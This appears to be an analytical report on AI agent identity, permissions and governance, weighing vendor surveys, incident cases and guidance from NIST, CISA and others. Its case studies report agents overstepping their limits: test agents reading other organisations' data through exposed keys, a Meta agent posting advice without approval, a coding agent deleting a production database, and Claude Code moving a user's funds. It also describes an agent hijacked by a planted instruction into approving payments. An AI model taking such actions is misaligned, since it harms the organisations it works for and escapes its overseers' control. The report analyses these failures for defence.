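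A third of Baron's respondents didn't know how often their agents' credentials were replaced, 9% said rarely or never, and 37% said at least weekly. In a survey of over 500 security professionals by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, 92% of organisations failed to replace machine credentials every 90 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. The results may differ so much because SANS asked about all software accounts, including old ones that companies are afraid of breaking, while Baron asked about agents.

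Replacing a credential leaves the agent's access unreviewed. The assistant's new key opens payroll just as the old one did, and somebody still has to ask whether the assistant needs payroll. In Baron's survey, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require, which fits the measurements of unused permissions among employees and software accounts.

### Do broad permissions cause incidents?

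Teleport, which sells identity and access software, commissioned telephone interviews in December 2025 with 205 people responsible for infrastructure security at organisations with at least 500 employees. In the resulting report, *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 70% of respondents said their AI systems had more privileges than a human would get for the same task. Teleport reports that 76% of organisations with "over-privileged" AI had incidents, against 17% of those with least privilege. It calls the AI's level of access the most predictive factor it found and recommends restricting access as the best investment a company can make.

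The gap is too wide to be chance, even though the least-privilege group probably contained only about 60 organisations. What it measures is less clear. Across the whole sample, 35% had confirmed an AI-related incident and another 24% only suspected one. If the over-privileged group is the 70% above, the two rates average to

0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% ≈ 58%

This nearly matches the 59% with confirmed or suspected incidents, so the comparison seems to include suspected incidents. Teleport also describes the result as "4.5x fewer incidents", but the survey compared the share of organisations that had any incident, not the number of incidents each had.

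The size of a company's AI programme could produce the whole gap. Suppose every agent has a 3% chance of causing an incident in a year, whatever its permissions. The chance that a company with n agents has at least one incident is then

1 − 0.97ⁿ

This is 17% with 6 agents and 76% with 47. Companies that use agents heavily may also give them broader permissions, because their agents do more kinds of work. Teleport's published comparison doesn't adjust for the number of agents or what they do.

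The same survey contains signs of this problem. Organisations that were confident in their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72%, against 33% for the others, but this doesn't show that lower confidence prevents incidents. Financial services had the highest rate, at 84%. Teleport attributes that to the sector being further along in adoption, but doesn't apply the same caution to its findings on permissions.

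Causation could also run the other way. A company that has just had an incident will probably inspect its agents' permissions, find that they are too broad and say so in the interview, while one that has never checked may assume that its agents have roughly the access a person would have.

The causal claim is still plausible. An agent that can't write to payroll can't corrupt it, and the formal argument for narrow permissions doesn't depend on a survey. But a company can't use the 76% and 17% figures to estimate how much its own risk would fall if it cut its agents' access. That would require comparing similar deployments, preferably by restricting permissions in some and leaving others alone.

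### Sponsors, samples and loose definitions

Surveys report similar incident rates partly because several organisers define incidents broadly. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm EMA. *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) describes another survey.

| Source | What counted | Share |
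|---|---|---|
| Teleport | Confirmed AI-related incident | 35% |
| Okta, March 2026 | AI-related security issue or close call | 58% |
| Teleport | Confirmed or suspected incident | 59% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, April 2026 | Incident related to an AI agent | 65% |
| Mascellino | Agent acted beyond its intended scope | 65% |
| Zorz | AI-related security issue or warning sign | 75% |

An agent that opens one unnecessary file has acted beyond its scope, and a blocked attempt to do so might count as a close call, though neither necessarily harms anyone. Only Teleport's 35% figure excludes unconfirmed cases by definition, and it covers AI in general, not just agents.

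Surveys define "agent" just as loosely. In its March question, Okta gave Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples of autonomous systems that act without human intervention, though many people use both mainly as assistants. SANS combined AI agents with other automations that need credentials. *AI Agent Security & Identity*, an online questionnaire for practitioners, defines agents as "automated, non-human systems acting on behalf of users or processes", which would include a nightly backup job. Such definitions inflate the count of agents and mix old service accounts with new systems.

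Anyone with the link can open that questionnaire, and people who bother to answer it are likely to care about agent identity already, perhaps because they have had trouble or run a mature programme. These two groups would bias the results in opposite directions, so a reader can't correct for them. Recruited panels have a milder version of this problem. They also differ in where their respondents live. A third of the security chiefs Okta surveyed were in the UK and only 14% were in the US.

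Sponsors have the most influence over a survey's questions and headlines. In its June report, Okta claims that companies with mature identity governance contain rogue agents faster, citing the 50% of "advanced" companies that revoke access within minutes, compared with 26% overall. But companies rated themselves, and the definition of "advanced" included automated, real-time access controls, which comes close to including fast revocation itself. Okta then recommends that readers consider its product for agents.

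The surveys agree most closely that companies can verify little about their agents. When asked broadly about visibility, 84% to 90% of respondents were confident, but no more than about half said they could identify every agent or audit every action. Vendors benefit from the low figures, and security staff may report gaps to win a bigger budget. Yet in ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 56% of respondents didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting one down.

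## Incidents and the permission checks that were missing

Surveys count incidents and rarely explain their causes, but published cases often include enough detail to show whose authority was used and which check was missing. In most of the well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, restricting the agent to the requesting user's permissions would not have prevented the harm. The share is this high partly because companies seldom publish the failures that this restriction is best at preventing.

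### Asana: one customer's data open to another

Asana, which makes project-tracking software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 that let customers query their Asana data from AI products such as ChatGPT. On 4 June it found a bug that could show one customer's data to users at another company, and it took the server offline until 17 June. UpGuard (2025), a security company that quoted Asana's notice to customers, thinks the bug was in the first release, so it probably lasted about five weeks. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), the data at risk included comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected.

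"Affected" means only that exposure was possible. Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the server, and UpGuard reports no indication that anyone viewed another company's records. But Asana asked customers to look through what they had retrieved and delete anything that wasn't theirs, so it apparently couldn't rule out that someone had.

The assistants were working for identified users with their own permissions. The failure was in the check that a record belongs to the same organisation as the person requesting it. A commentator in SANS's *NewsBites* blamed incomplete enforcement of access control. Lyons noted in The Register that Asana's incident report left out the coding error, so it is unknown.

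Correct per-user limits would have prevented this exposure, since nobody's permissions at one company include another company's files. Asana presumably intended such a limit, but its software failed to apply it. Customers couldn't have added the check because it had to run on Asana's server. They could only choose whether to turn the feature on and which accounts to connect.

That second choice may have affected how much data was exposed. According to the notice, the exposure was limited to data within the MCP user's permissions. If this refers to the user whose data leaked, a company that had connected one account with narrow permissions risked much less than one that had connected an administrator's account. The SANS commentator instead read it as a limit on the types of data the viewer could see.

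Asana told customers about the bug on 16 June, 12 days after finding it. Until then, its public status page did not indicate a data exposure. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the status page entry, lists a minor event called "MCP Maintenance".

### Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Customers connect it to their own systems, such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to the company's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that customers had granted to Drift.

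*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves used the tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. Google, where Larsen and colleagues work, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

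The thieves bypassed the chat agent and presented its tokens directly to Salesforce, which accepted them, so no model made a mistake here. A check that the program presenting a token was really Drift would have stopped them, unless they had also stolen whatever Drift used to prove its identity. Short-lived access tokens would not have been enough, because the thieves also had refresh tokens and could renew their access.

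The authority was what each customer had granted to Drift. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to look for unusual activity by "the Drift connection user", which suggests that each company's connection ran under a single login. Separate access for each user would have helped less than it might seem. Suppose a supplier stores tokens for Maya, Daniel and Priya. Any one request through the agent is limited to one person's rights, but a thief who takes the whole store gets

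(R(Maya) ∪ R(Daniel) ∪ R(Priya)) ∩ A

where A is the ceiling on what the agent may do. If the ceiling includes all six rights, the thief has all six. Lowering it reduces the loss, as does deleting each person's token when their task ends.

The thieves also stole tokens for Drift's email connection, but did less damage with them. They opened mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens gave access only to accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the thieves couldn't reach other accounts in the same companies.

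The thieves searched the Salesforce data for passwords and keys to other cloud services, which Google thinks was their main purpose. Someone with permission to read support cases may therefore also be able to use any password pasted into one, although no list of permissions would show this.

CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into its GitHub account or why the tokens were stored in that cloud environment.

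### Test agents in India: credentials left in the open

In an advisory dated 15 October 2026 (*Advisories*), India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned about agents that AI developers were testing on the internet. Several developers had told the agency that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data. The agents got in through exposed credentials and overly permissive cloud roles. Credentials were exposed in places including source code and the public history of code repositories, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026).

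The agents in India exceeded their assigned tasks, apparently using access that was already available instead of exploiting software flaws. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) relays TechCrunch's contrast with a July incident, in which OpenAI's agents did exploit such flaws at the French company Hugging Face. CERT-In didn't name the developers or the organisations, or say whether the agents had changed anything.

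The authority belonged to the organisations the agents entered. The intersection rule would have given the agents no access, because the people running the tests had no rights in those systems. But a service that accepts a key from anyone who holds it has no user to look up, so it can't apply the rule.

Two other kinds of check could have worked. The developers could have enforced the task's limits outside the model, such as with a network filter that allowed connections only to the systems in the test. The organisations could have removed the exposed keys and narrowed the cloud roles. Leaving a key in place was especially risky because agents in separate operations could find and use the same exposed credential, as CERT-In observed.

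None of the organisations noticed the access. They learned of it only because the developers reviewed their own tests and reported what they found.

### Meta: advice that an engineer followed

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague asked an AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer on the forum without the colleague's permission. The advice was wrong, and when an employee followed it, large amounts of company data became accessible to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level.

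ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the duration as over two hours, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) gives nearly two. Both trace back to a report in The Information, so their agreement on the main events is not independent confirmation. Meta confirmed the incident but told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled". This may well be true, since the wrong people can have access to data without misusing it.

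The agent never opened the data. It posted on the forum, which its user presumably also had the right to do. The employee then changed a system using their own permissions. Both steps would probably have passed the intersection rule, so tighter limits on the agent's access to data might not have helped. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output".

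Two checks were missing or failed. The agent should have needed approval before posting, though this would have helped only if the colleague had spotted the mistake. A more dependable check would have examined the change itself. Software can compare who could read the data before a change with who could read it afterwards, and apply it automatically only if

readers after the change ⊆ readers before the change

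Progent applies the same kind of test when a model rewrites an agent's rules. If Meta had used such a test, a change that gave more people access would have gone to whoever was responsible for the data, regardless of where the advice came from.

Summaries of the incident can leave out the employee who followed the agent's advice. One example is OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, which attributes the exposure to an agent that gave bad advice and "acted without approval". Anyone who classified incidents from such entries could easily count this one as a failure to limit an agent's access.

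### Cyera's 188 cases without an attacker

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) is a collection of cases by Cyera, which sells security for data and AI agents. Halamish and Tokarev began with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included OECD trackers, the AI Incident Database, safety research, the security press and online discussions of production failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to research the records, pick out cases in which an agent had caused damage, and group them. Cyera's researchers then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies, of which 188 involved no outside attacker.

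Cyera calls the 344 cases verified, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain what a case needed to qualify. Several of their examples are complaints that one user posted on GitHub. In one, a user found a new cloud project with billing attached, and it remained unclear what had triggered its creation. The collection also goes beyond workplace agents to include robotaxis that stopped and stranded passengers, and a Sears customer service system whose records were in a publicly accessible database. The Sears case looks like an ordinary storage mistake and may not have involved any decision by an agent.

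The categories don't add up either.

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Weak access control, bypassed safeguards or excess privileges | 59 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Real-world damage | 137 |
| Total | 218 |

That is 30 more than 188. Some cases may belong to two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say so, and they later give 18 for what seems to be the exposed-data category. The individual cases in the collection are therefore more useful than its proportions.

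One of those cases happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026, a coding agent was supposed to be working in the company's test environment. It ran into a problem with a credential and sent a command to the live system that deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old copy kept elsewhere, so some recent data was permanently lost.

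Halamish and Tokarev recommend that an agent never have more access than its user. That rule wouldn't have protected PocketOS's live database if the agent's user was allowed to delete it, as people who run a small company's systems often are. The agent lacked an enforced task limit confining it to the test environment. Requiring separate credentials to delete the database and its backups would also have reduced the damage.

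In a similar failure at Amazon Web Services, an agent decided while troubleshooting to "delete and recreate" part of a production environment, which took down cost-analysis systems for about 13 hours. An engineer who maintains such an environment may well need permission to delete parts of it.

A user asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position. According to the user's complaint, it wrote and ran code that moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar, from one of the user's wallets to another. This was nearly all the money available. Because the money belonged to the user, no limit based on the user's own permissions could have blocked the transfer, but a task limit that allowed only closing that one position would have blocked it.

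### Missing checks and missing cases

| Case | Whose authority | Missing or failed check | Would limiting access by user have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asana | The users' | Match each record to the user's organisation | Yes, if Asana's software had applied the limit correctly |
| Salesloft Drift | Drift's, granted by its customers | Confirm that Drift is presenting the token | No, but narrower grants would have reduced the loss |
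| Test agents in India | The affected organisations' | Confine the test; remove exposed keys; narrow cloud roles | No, because a bare key identifies no requesting user |
| Meta | The employee's, after the agent's advice | Review any change that gives more people access | Probably not |
| PocketOS | Unclear, but sufficient to delete live data | Confine the agent to the test environment; protect backups | Not if the user could delete the database |
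| Cryptocurrency transfer | The account holder's | Limit the task to one position | No |

Only one row has a "yes", but this is weak evidence against limiting access by user. The intersection rule is designed for colleagues with different permissions who share one agent, and none of these cases involved that situation. If Daniel reads the March salaries through a shared assistant, nothing stops working. Maya may never find out, and even if she does, the company has little reason to announce it. It took deliberate tests by Pluto Security to reveal information passing between users of Claude Tag in this quiet way.

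Halamish and Tokarev agree that the public record is uneven. They expect weak access control and exposed data to be heavily underreported, because companies can quietly reverse the change or miss it altogether, while the deletion of a production database is much harder to hide.

The number of published cases depends on four things:

published cases = agent tasks × failure rate × share noticed × share of those published

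The public knows only how many incidents are published, not how many occur. Suppose that in one year shared agents delete important data 1,000 times and show employees records they aren't allowed to see 1,000 times. If companies notice 95% of the deletions and 5% of the disclosures, and publish a tenth of what they notice, the public will learn of 95 deletions and five disclosures. Deletions would then seem 19 times as common as disclosures, even though both happened equally often.

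Dividing Cyera's 188 cases by its 7,246 records gives 2.6%, but this isn't a failure rate, because the records are reports of incidents and other problems and leave out the many tasks that agents completed safely.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. If tasks grew tenfold while the failure rate halved, published cases would still increase fivefold, assuming companies noticed and disclosed the same share of failures.

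## What governing many agents requires

The bodies that advise companies on agents have few reliable counts of incidents, so they have relied mostly on expert judgement, public comments and hypothetical cases. Their advice, almost all of it voluntary, still agrees on the basics: each agent should have its own identity and narrow permissions, and a company should be able to trace an agent's actions back to a person.

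### What the guidance asks for

NIST has looked closely at agents' permissions, but its work is at an early stage. Booth and colleagues published a concept paper in February 2026 to help NIST decide whether to build a demonstration, and much of it consists of questions. They asked what information an agent's identity should contain, and whether an agent should keep one identity or get a new one for each task. They also asked how to make tamper-proof logs that trace every action to a person's authorisation. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses.

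NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, draws on those responses and criticises the common habit of giving an agent an employee's login, especially where an organisation has to prove who acted, as when making financial transactions or sharing health information. NIST wants every agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. Agents that run on an employee's computer under that employee's account are a particular problem because they also make it hard to keep a central list of agents.

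Hundreds of responses are good evidence that practitioners run into these problems, but they can't establish how common the problems are, because the respondents chose to write in. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October, and Galluzzo's November talk described a planned demonstration project. NIST intends to finish with a voluntary practice guide based on systems built in its laboratories from commercial products. The project will start with agents inside a company and leave out unknown agents from outside.

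One related piece of work is complete. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing access tokens to attackers.

CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber security agency, announced joint guidance from six national agencies on the "careful adoption" of agents on 1 May. The guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). Enterprise Security Tech reports that the agencies recommend a distinct identity for each agent, tightly limited privileges and continuous verification. In one scenario, an attacker takes over an agent with excessive permissions and has it approve payments, while the audit log looks normal. Companies can test for this kind of attack, but the scenario doesn't show how likely it is.

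In January, Singapore launched a framework for agentic AI that MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, describes the framework's contents as emerging best practices. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. That duty doesn't come from the framework, so it also applies to companies that don't follow it. The framework covers both agents that a company builds and those it obtains from others.

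*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, labels its core principles "imperatives". The word can make them look compulsory, but the group has no power to impose them.

The Gradient Institute wrote *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* for the Australian government as an analysis, without policy recommendations. It sorts multi-agent systems by who can govern them. If Maya's assistant passes work to her company's report agent, the company controls both agents and can change either. If her assistant negotiates with a supplier's agent on a shared platform, the two companies need agreed rules, and neither can enforce them alone. On the open internet, there may be no common authority. Controls from the simpler settings still apply in the harder ones, but they are not enough on their own.

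The institute drew on published research and consultation with people in industry. Its analysis focuses on failures between agents and excludes cases where a person breaks the agreed rules. It therefore covers two purchasing agents that jointly overspend, but not Daniel's attempt to get the salaries.

| Guidance | Status | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's concept paper | Draft that asks questions | Consultation |
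| NIST's August post | Advice | Public comments and practitioners' experience |
| Six-agency guidance | Advice | Expert judgement and scenarios |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary, alongside existing legal accountability | Emerging practice |
| *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Analysis | Research and industry consultation |

A company can bind itself to any of this by writing it into staff rules and supplier contracts. It then has to decide how the general principles apply to each agent, from proposal to deletion.

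### From registration to retirement

A company should register an agent before giving it any credentials. The entry needs to state the agent's purpose, its owner, the services it can reach, who can instruct it and when its registration expires. If two channels use the same product with different permissions, the company should register two agents, because a single entry would hide the difference. For agents that exist only for minutes, the company can register the template and log each copy. NIST warns that short-lived agents need equally short-lived credentials, which companies often overlook.

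Booth and colleagues suggest using SCIM, an existing standard, to automate creating, updating and removing agents' accounts across systems. Registering the shared assistant could then create its accounts in payroll, the code repository and the ledger, and retiring it could remove all three. SCIM doesn't determine what those accounts may do, and it can't manage accounts on a service that doesn't support it.

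Each agent's owner should be a named person. Surace, quoted in Enterprise Security Tech, wants someone to sign off on what each agent can do, which systems it can access and which risks it may take. A department can't do this well, since everyone in it can assume a colleague is watching. The owner needs a deputy and the power to stop the agent without asking anyone.

However, the person responsible for each service should set the agent's limits there, rather than the agent's owner. Whoever is responsible for payroll, for example, knows which payroll operations are dangerous and has to deal with the consequences. Similarly, the ledger's owner should set the limits for the ledger. Each limit needs a recorded reason so that a later reviewer can judge whether it still makes sense.

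Sharing the agent with more people calls for a new approval even if its permissions stay the same. Suppose Maya and Priya have an assistant with a fixed set of rights F, consisting of payroll read and ledger read, which both of them hold. Someone then proposes to add Daniel. The rights he would gain through the assistant are

F \ R(Daniel) = {payroll read}

where the backslash means "everything in F that Daniel doesn't already have". If the result is empty, the agent's owner can approve the change alone. Here it isn't, so payroll's owner has to agree, or the company has to check each request against the requester's own permissions. Someone also has to check the assistant's memory and the channel's history for old salary figures.

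Periodic review takes a lot of time at scale. The earlier example of 200 agents and 40 services had 8,000 limits. At two minutes each, one full review takes about 267 hours, and reviewers working at that pace would probably approve nearly everything. A company does better to review write access to payroll every quarter and read access to harmless material once a year. Events such as the arrival of a new tool, model or group of users should also trigger an immediate review. When an agent gains a connection, the reviewer should look at all of that agent's connections together.

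When something goes wrong, the company should first stop the agent from taking new actions. The agent's owner should be able to do this from outside the agent, without relying on the model to obey an instruction. The company should then cancel the agent's tokens and hold its queued tasks. It should copy the agent's memory and logs before anyone cleans them up, because they may be the only record of what happened. Service owners can then identify the affected records and people. The company should add the missing check before restarting the agent, and perhaps limit it to read access for the first few weeks.

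Agents are easiest to retire if their registrations expire unless someone renews them. Otherwise, a forgotten agent may run for years. When a company retires an agent, it has to close the agent's accounts and delete or hand over its memory. The company should keep the logs, because questions about an agent's actions often arise after the agent is retired.

### When people move and tasks remain

If Daniel moves from engineering to finance, the intersection rule adjusts what the assistant can access for him, but not everything from his old job updates automatically. He may still belong to an engineering channel whose agent uses fixed permissions, and tasks he queued last week may be waiting to run. He may also have told an agent to stop asking before it changes code. A job change should therefore cancel his standing approvals, trigger a review of his channels and require a new permission check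 for every queued task.

An owner's departure is harder to handle because it affects people who did nothing to cause it. Stopping the agent at once could disrupt payroll, but leaving it alone could mean that nobody is responsible for it. A staged rule avoids both problems. On the owner's last day, responsibility passes to the deputy, who has 14 days to accept it or name someone else. If nobody accepts, the agent loses write access, keeps read access for another 14 days, and then stops. The company must also check whether any of the agent's connections used the departing owner's personal login, because those connections will either fail without warning or keep working under the name of someone who has left.

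Scheduled tasks combine these problems. Priya might set up a weekly report comparing payroll with the ledger, then leave the company. If the task runs as Priya, it stops when the company closes her account, perhaps in the week before an audit. If it runs under the agent identity, it may keep sending payroll figures to a recipient list that nobody has checked since she left.

The company can treat the task as a grant with a current sponsor. It runs under the agent identity, but before each run the system calculates

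E(task) = R(sponsor) ∩ A ∩ T

where A is the agent's ceiling and T is what the task needs. The sponsor must be someone who currently holds the necessary rights. When Priya leaves, R(sponsor) becomes empty and the task pauses until another qualified person takes it over. The system should warn the owner in advance, and it needs to check the recipients again before every run as well. This rule adds some work, but a report that no qualified person will sponsor for a few minutes a quarter probably isn't worth keeping.

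### Who may grant what to whom

Holding a right does not necessarily include being allowed to pass it on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the term "meta-permissions" for rules about who may grant which permissions. It describes delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing up work.

Let G(g) be the set of pairs (r, x) such that g may grant right r to x. G(g) need not match R(g), the rights g can use. Maya can change salaries, but the company may not want her to give that right to an agent she builds. The company may also want an IT administrator to connect the assistant to payroll but not to read anyone's pay.

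| Who | May grant | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll's owner | Any payroll right, as a ceiling | A registered agent |
| Maya | Use of her own payroll rights, for one task | The shared assistant |
| The assistant's owner | Permission to instruct the assistant | Employees, subject to the sharing check |
| The assistant | Part of what it received for the current task | The company's own report agent |

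Under fixed permissions, separating R from G leaves a loophole. An administrator can connect the assistant to payroll, ask it for salaries and receive data they could not open directly. The intersection rule closes it because the administrator's request can use only the rights in R(administrator) ∩ A, which still include no right to payroll. The rule fails if the administrator can also edit R(administrator), so changes to an administrator's own permissions need a second person.

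An agent's power to grant permissions should be narrower still, and should never let it expand its own. Attenuation limits how much access the assistant can pass on, while a meta-permission determines whether it can pass on any, and to which agents. For example, the assistant might be allowed to give the report agent read access to the March salaries but not to give an outside analysis service any access.

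Long chains of agents bring another risk, which Tomašev and colleagues take from research on human organisations. People who accept an authority have a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions that they carry out without thinking. If each agent in a chain accepts any request that breaks no explicit rule, a small misunderstanding at the start can reach the end unchallenged. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to query ambiguous requests, even when the requests are technically permitted. A company could reasonably use these queries as an extra safeguard, but it still needs a firm limit because the queries depend on the model's judgement.

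Tomašev and colleagues also argue for stricter controls on tasks that cannot be undone, such as sending an email to an outsider, deleting a database or making a financial trade, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. A company can divide G on this basis, letting users grant reversible tasks themselves and requiring the owner of the service or a second person to grant irreversible ones. Tomašev and colleagues do not test their framework, so their paper supports the reasoning behind such a rule but does not measure how much harm the rule prevents.

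### When one agent serves both requester and approver

Financial controls often require one person to request a payment and another to approve it. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent, using only ordinary permissions, defeats such controls without anyone intending it. A team in a hurry gives a procurement agent an existing service account with broad rights. Within two weeks, the agent has bought items outside policy, awarded contracts without competition and renewed others at outdated prices. It has also changed suppliers' bank details while tidying up data, and the finance system approved those changes automatically.

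A shared assistant can cause a less obvious version of the problem. Suppose Maya asks it to correct a salary, and it asks Priya to approve the change. If the assistant uses one login for both steps, payroll records the same principal as requester and approver. Payroll will refuse the change if it enforces separation of duties. Otherwise, it will accept the change even if no second person has seen it.

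Using a separate agent for approvals doesn't solve this by itself. Maya might control both agents, or both might read the same document containing a planted instruction. The rule has to apply to the people behind the request:

person who requested ≠ person who approved

Even two different people may not provide two independent checks. Suppose Maya and Priya each miss one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss an error in

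0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

of cases. But if both rely on the assistant's summary and the summary gives the wrong figure, Priya is likely to miss whatever Maya missed, and the joint rate could be as high as 10%. Priya should therefore see the old and new salary on a page that payroll itself produces, and approve there under her own login. Her approval should cover only those exact values, so that any later edit cancels it. A message in the chat saying "looks fine" should count for nothing, because the assistant could attach it to the wrong request.

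The assistant can still prepare the correction, find the supporting documents and remind Priya that a decision is waiting, as long as it cannot make that decision itself.

### A log that names the user, the agent and the grant

Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, summarises what two industry coalitions told NIST about audit. They want logs that distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did, and that record the terms of the delegation. For Maya's correction, an entry might look like this:

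```json
{
  "time": "2026-04-02T09:14:07Z",
  "user": "maya",
  "trigger": "direct request",
  "agent": "team-assistant",
  "grant": "G-118",
  "action": "payroll-write",
  "record": "employee 2041, March",
  "approved_by": "priya",
  "result": "completed"
}
```

The entry lists the user, the agent and a grant number, which leads to a separate record of who allowed the action, for what purpose and until when. The grant number is the field companies are most likely to leave out, but it becomes useful when a grant turns out to be a mistake. If payroll's owner discovers that grant G-118 was too broad, one search for that number finds everything any agent did under it.

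When a scheduled task runs, the log should name the task's sponsor and record "schedule" in the trigger field. Otherwise, a reader might think the sponsor had asked for the action just before it ran.

Payroll should write this entry from the credentials it has verified, because a confused or compromised assistant can name the wrong person. Booth and colleagues ask how to make such records tamper-proof. One common method is to send each entry immediately to a store where the agent can add records but not change them. In the agencies' payment scenario, even a perfect log would prove only that the agent used valid authority, while the instruction that misled it may be in an email that nobody saved. Booth and colleagues therefore also want to track where prompts and other inputs came from.

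Detailed logs create a privacy problem. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. A log that names every requester can reveal that an employee asked about sick leave or looked up the notice period. Managers might use it to monitor staff, although the company collected it to monitor agents. The log should have a separate read permission, held by a few investigators, and should refer to a salary record without copying the salary.

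### A one-page policy for Maya, Daniel and Priya

The company can now write down how the shared assistant should work. Lena, who runs business systems, owns the assistant, and Omar is her deputy. The assistant's ceiling includes all six rights because software checks each request against the requester's permissions before passing it to a service.

| Request | Authority used | Second person |
|---|---|---|
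| Maya asks for a payroll summary | Maya's | None |
| Priya looks up salaries to reconcile the ledger | Priya's | Payroll's owner, beyond 20 records a day |
| Maya corrects a salary | Maya's, for that record only | Priya, on payroll's own approval page |
| Priya corrects a ledger entry | Priya's, for that entry only | A finance colleague, above $1,000 |
| Daniel changes code | Daniel's | Another engineer, before release |
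| Daniel asks for salaries | None: the assistant refuses | Nobody can approve this in chat |
| Anyone asks for a ledger figure | The requester's | None |
| Monthly payroll total for Maya and Priya | Agent identity, through a program that returns only the total | Payroll's owner, at set-up and every 90 days |
| The assistant starts work that nobody requested | Agent identity, with ledger read only | Someone who holds the right, for anything more |
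| Anyone sends material outside the company | The requester's | The owner of the data |

Four rules apply to every row:

1. The assistant answers in a channel only with material that everyone there may see. Otherwise it replies privately.
2. It can't change this policy, its ceiling or its list of users.
3. Each action produces a log entry naming the user or sponsor, the agent and the grant.
4. Lena reviews the policy every quarter. Lena, Omar or the owner of any connected service can cut off the assistant's access.

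Most requests run as the user because a person is present and the service can apply that person's limits. The agent's own identity covers only jobs that have no requester when they run, and each of these jobs has a narrow right. Ordinary code calculates the monthly total, so a planted instruction can't turn it into a list of individual salaries. When the assistant starts work by itself, the policy uses the one right that all three colleagues share.

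If Daniel needs payroll data for his job, payroll's owner should change his permissions through the normal process, so that every agent and application treats him the same way. His row may seem harsh, since Maya could agree in chat to show him a figure, but that exception would exist only in the assistant, where few people would think to look for it.

Priya's approval right is separate from the six rights in the example. It lets her accept or reject a pending correction, but not write one. The policy also needs to name a substitute for her, because a correction due before tonight's payroll run can't wait until she returns from holiday. If nobody else is authorized to approve it, somebody will probably find a way to bypass the approval.

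### Central control and control by teams

The policy required decisions from Lena, from the owners of payroll and the other services, and from the three colleagues. A company with hundreds of agents has to decide how many such decisions a central office should make. A central office can keep one register, apply the same rules everywhere and shut down a compromised agent across all services. It can also see combinations that no single team would notice. Teams know what their work requires, but each tends to weigh its own benefit from a new connection more heavily than the risk to everyone else.

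Central approval quickly becomes a bottleneck. If 200 agents each make five requests a day and each request takes two minutes to decide, the office faces about 33 hours of decisions daily, more than four full-time people can handle. Tomašev and colleagues connect this to "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise well, and ask how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They give no number, but note that the span in human organisations depends on the goal and the field. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of larger systems.

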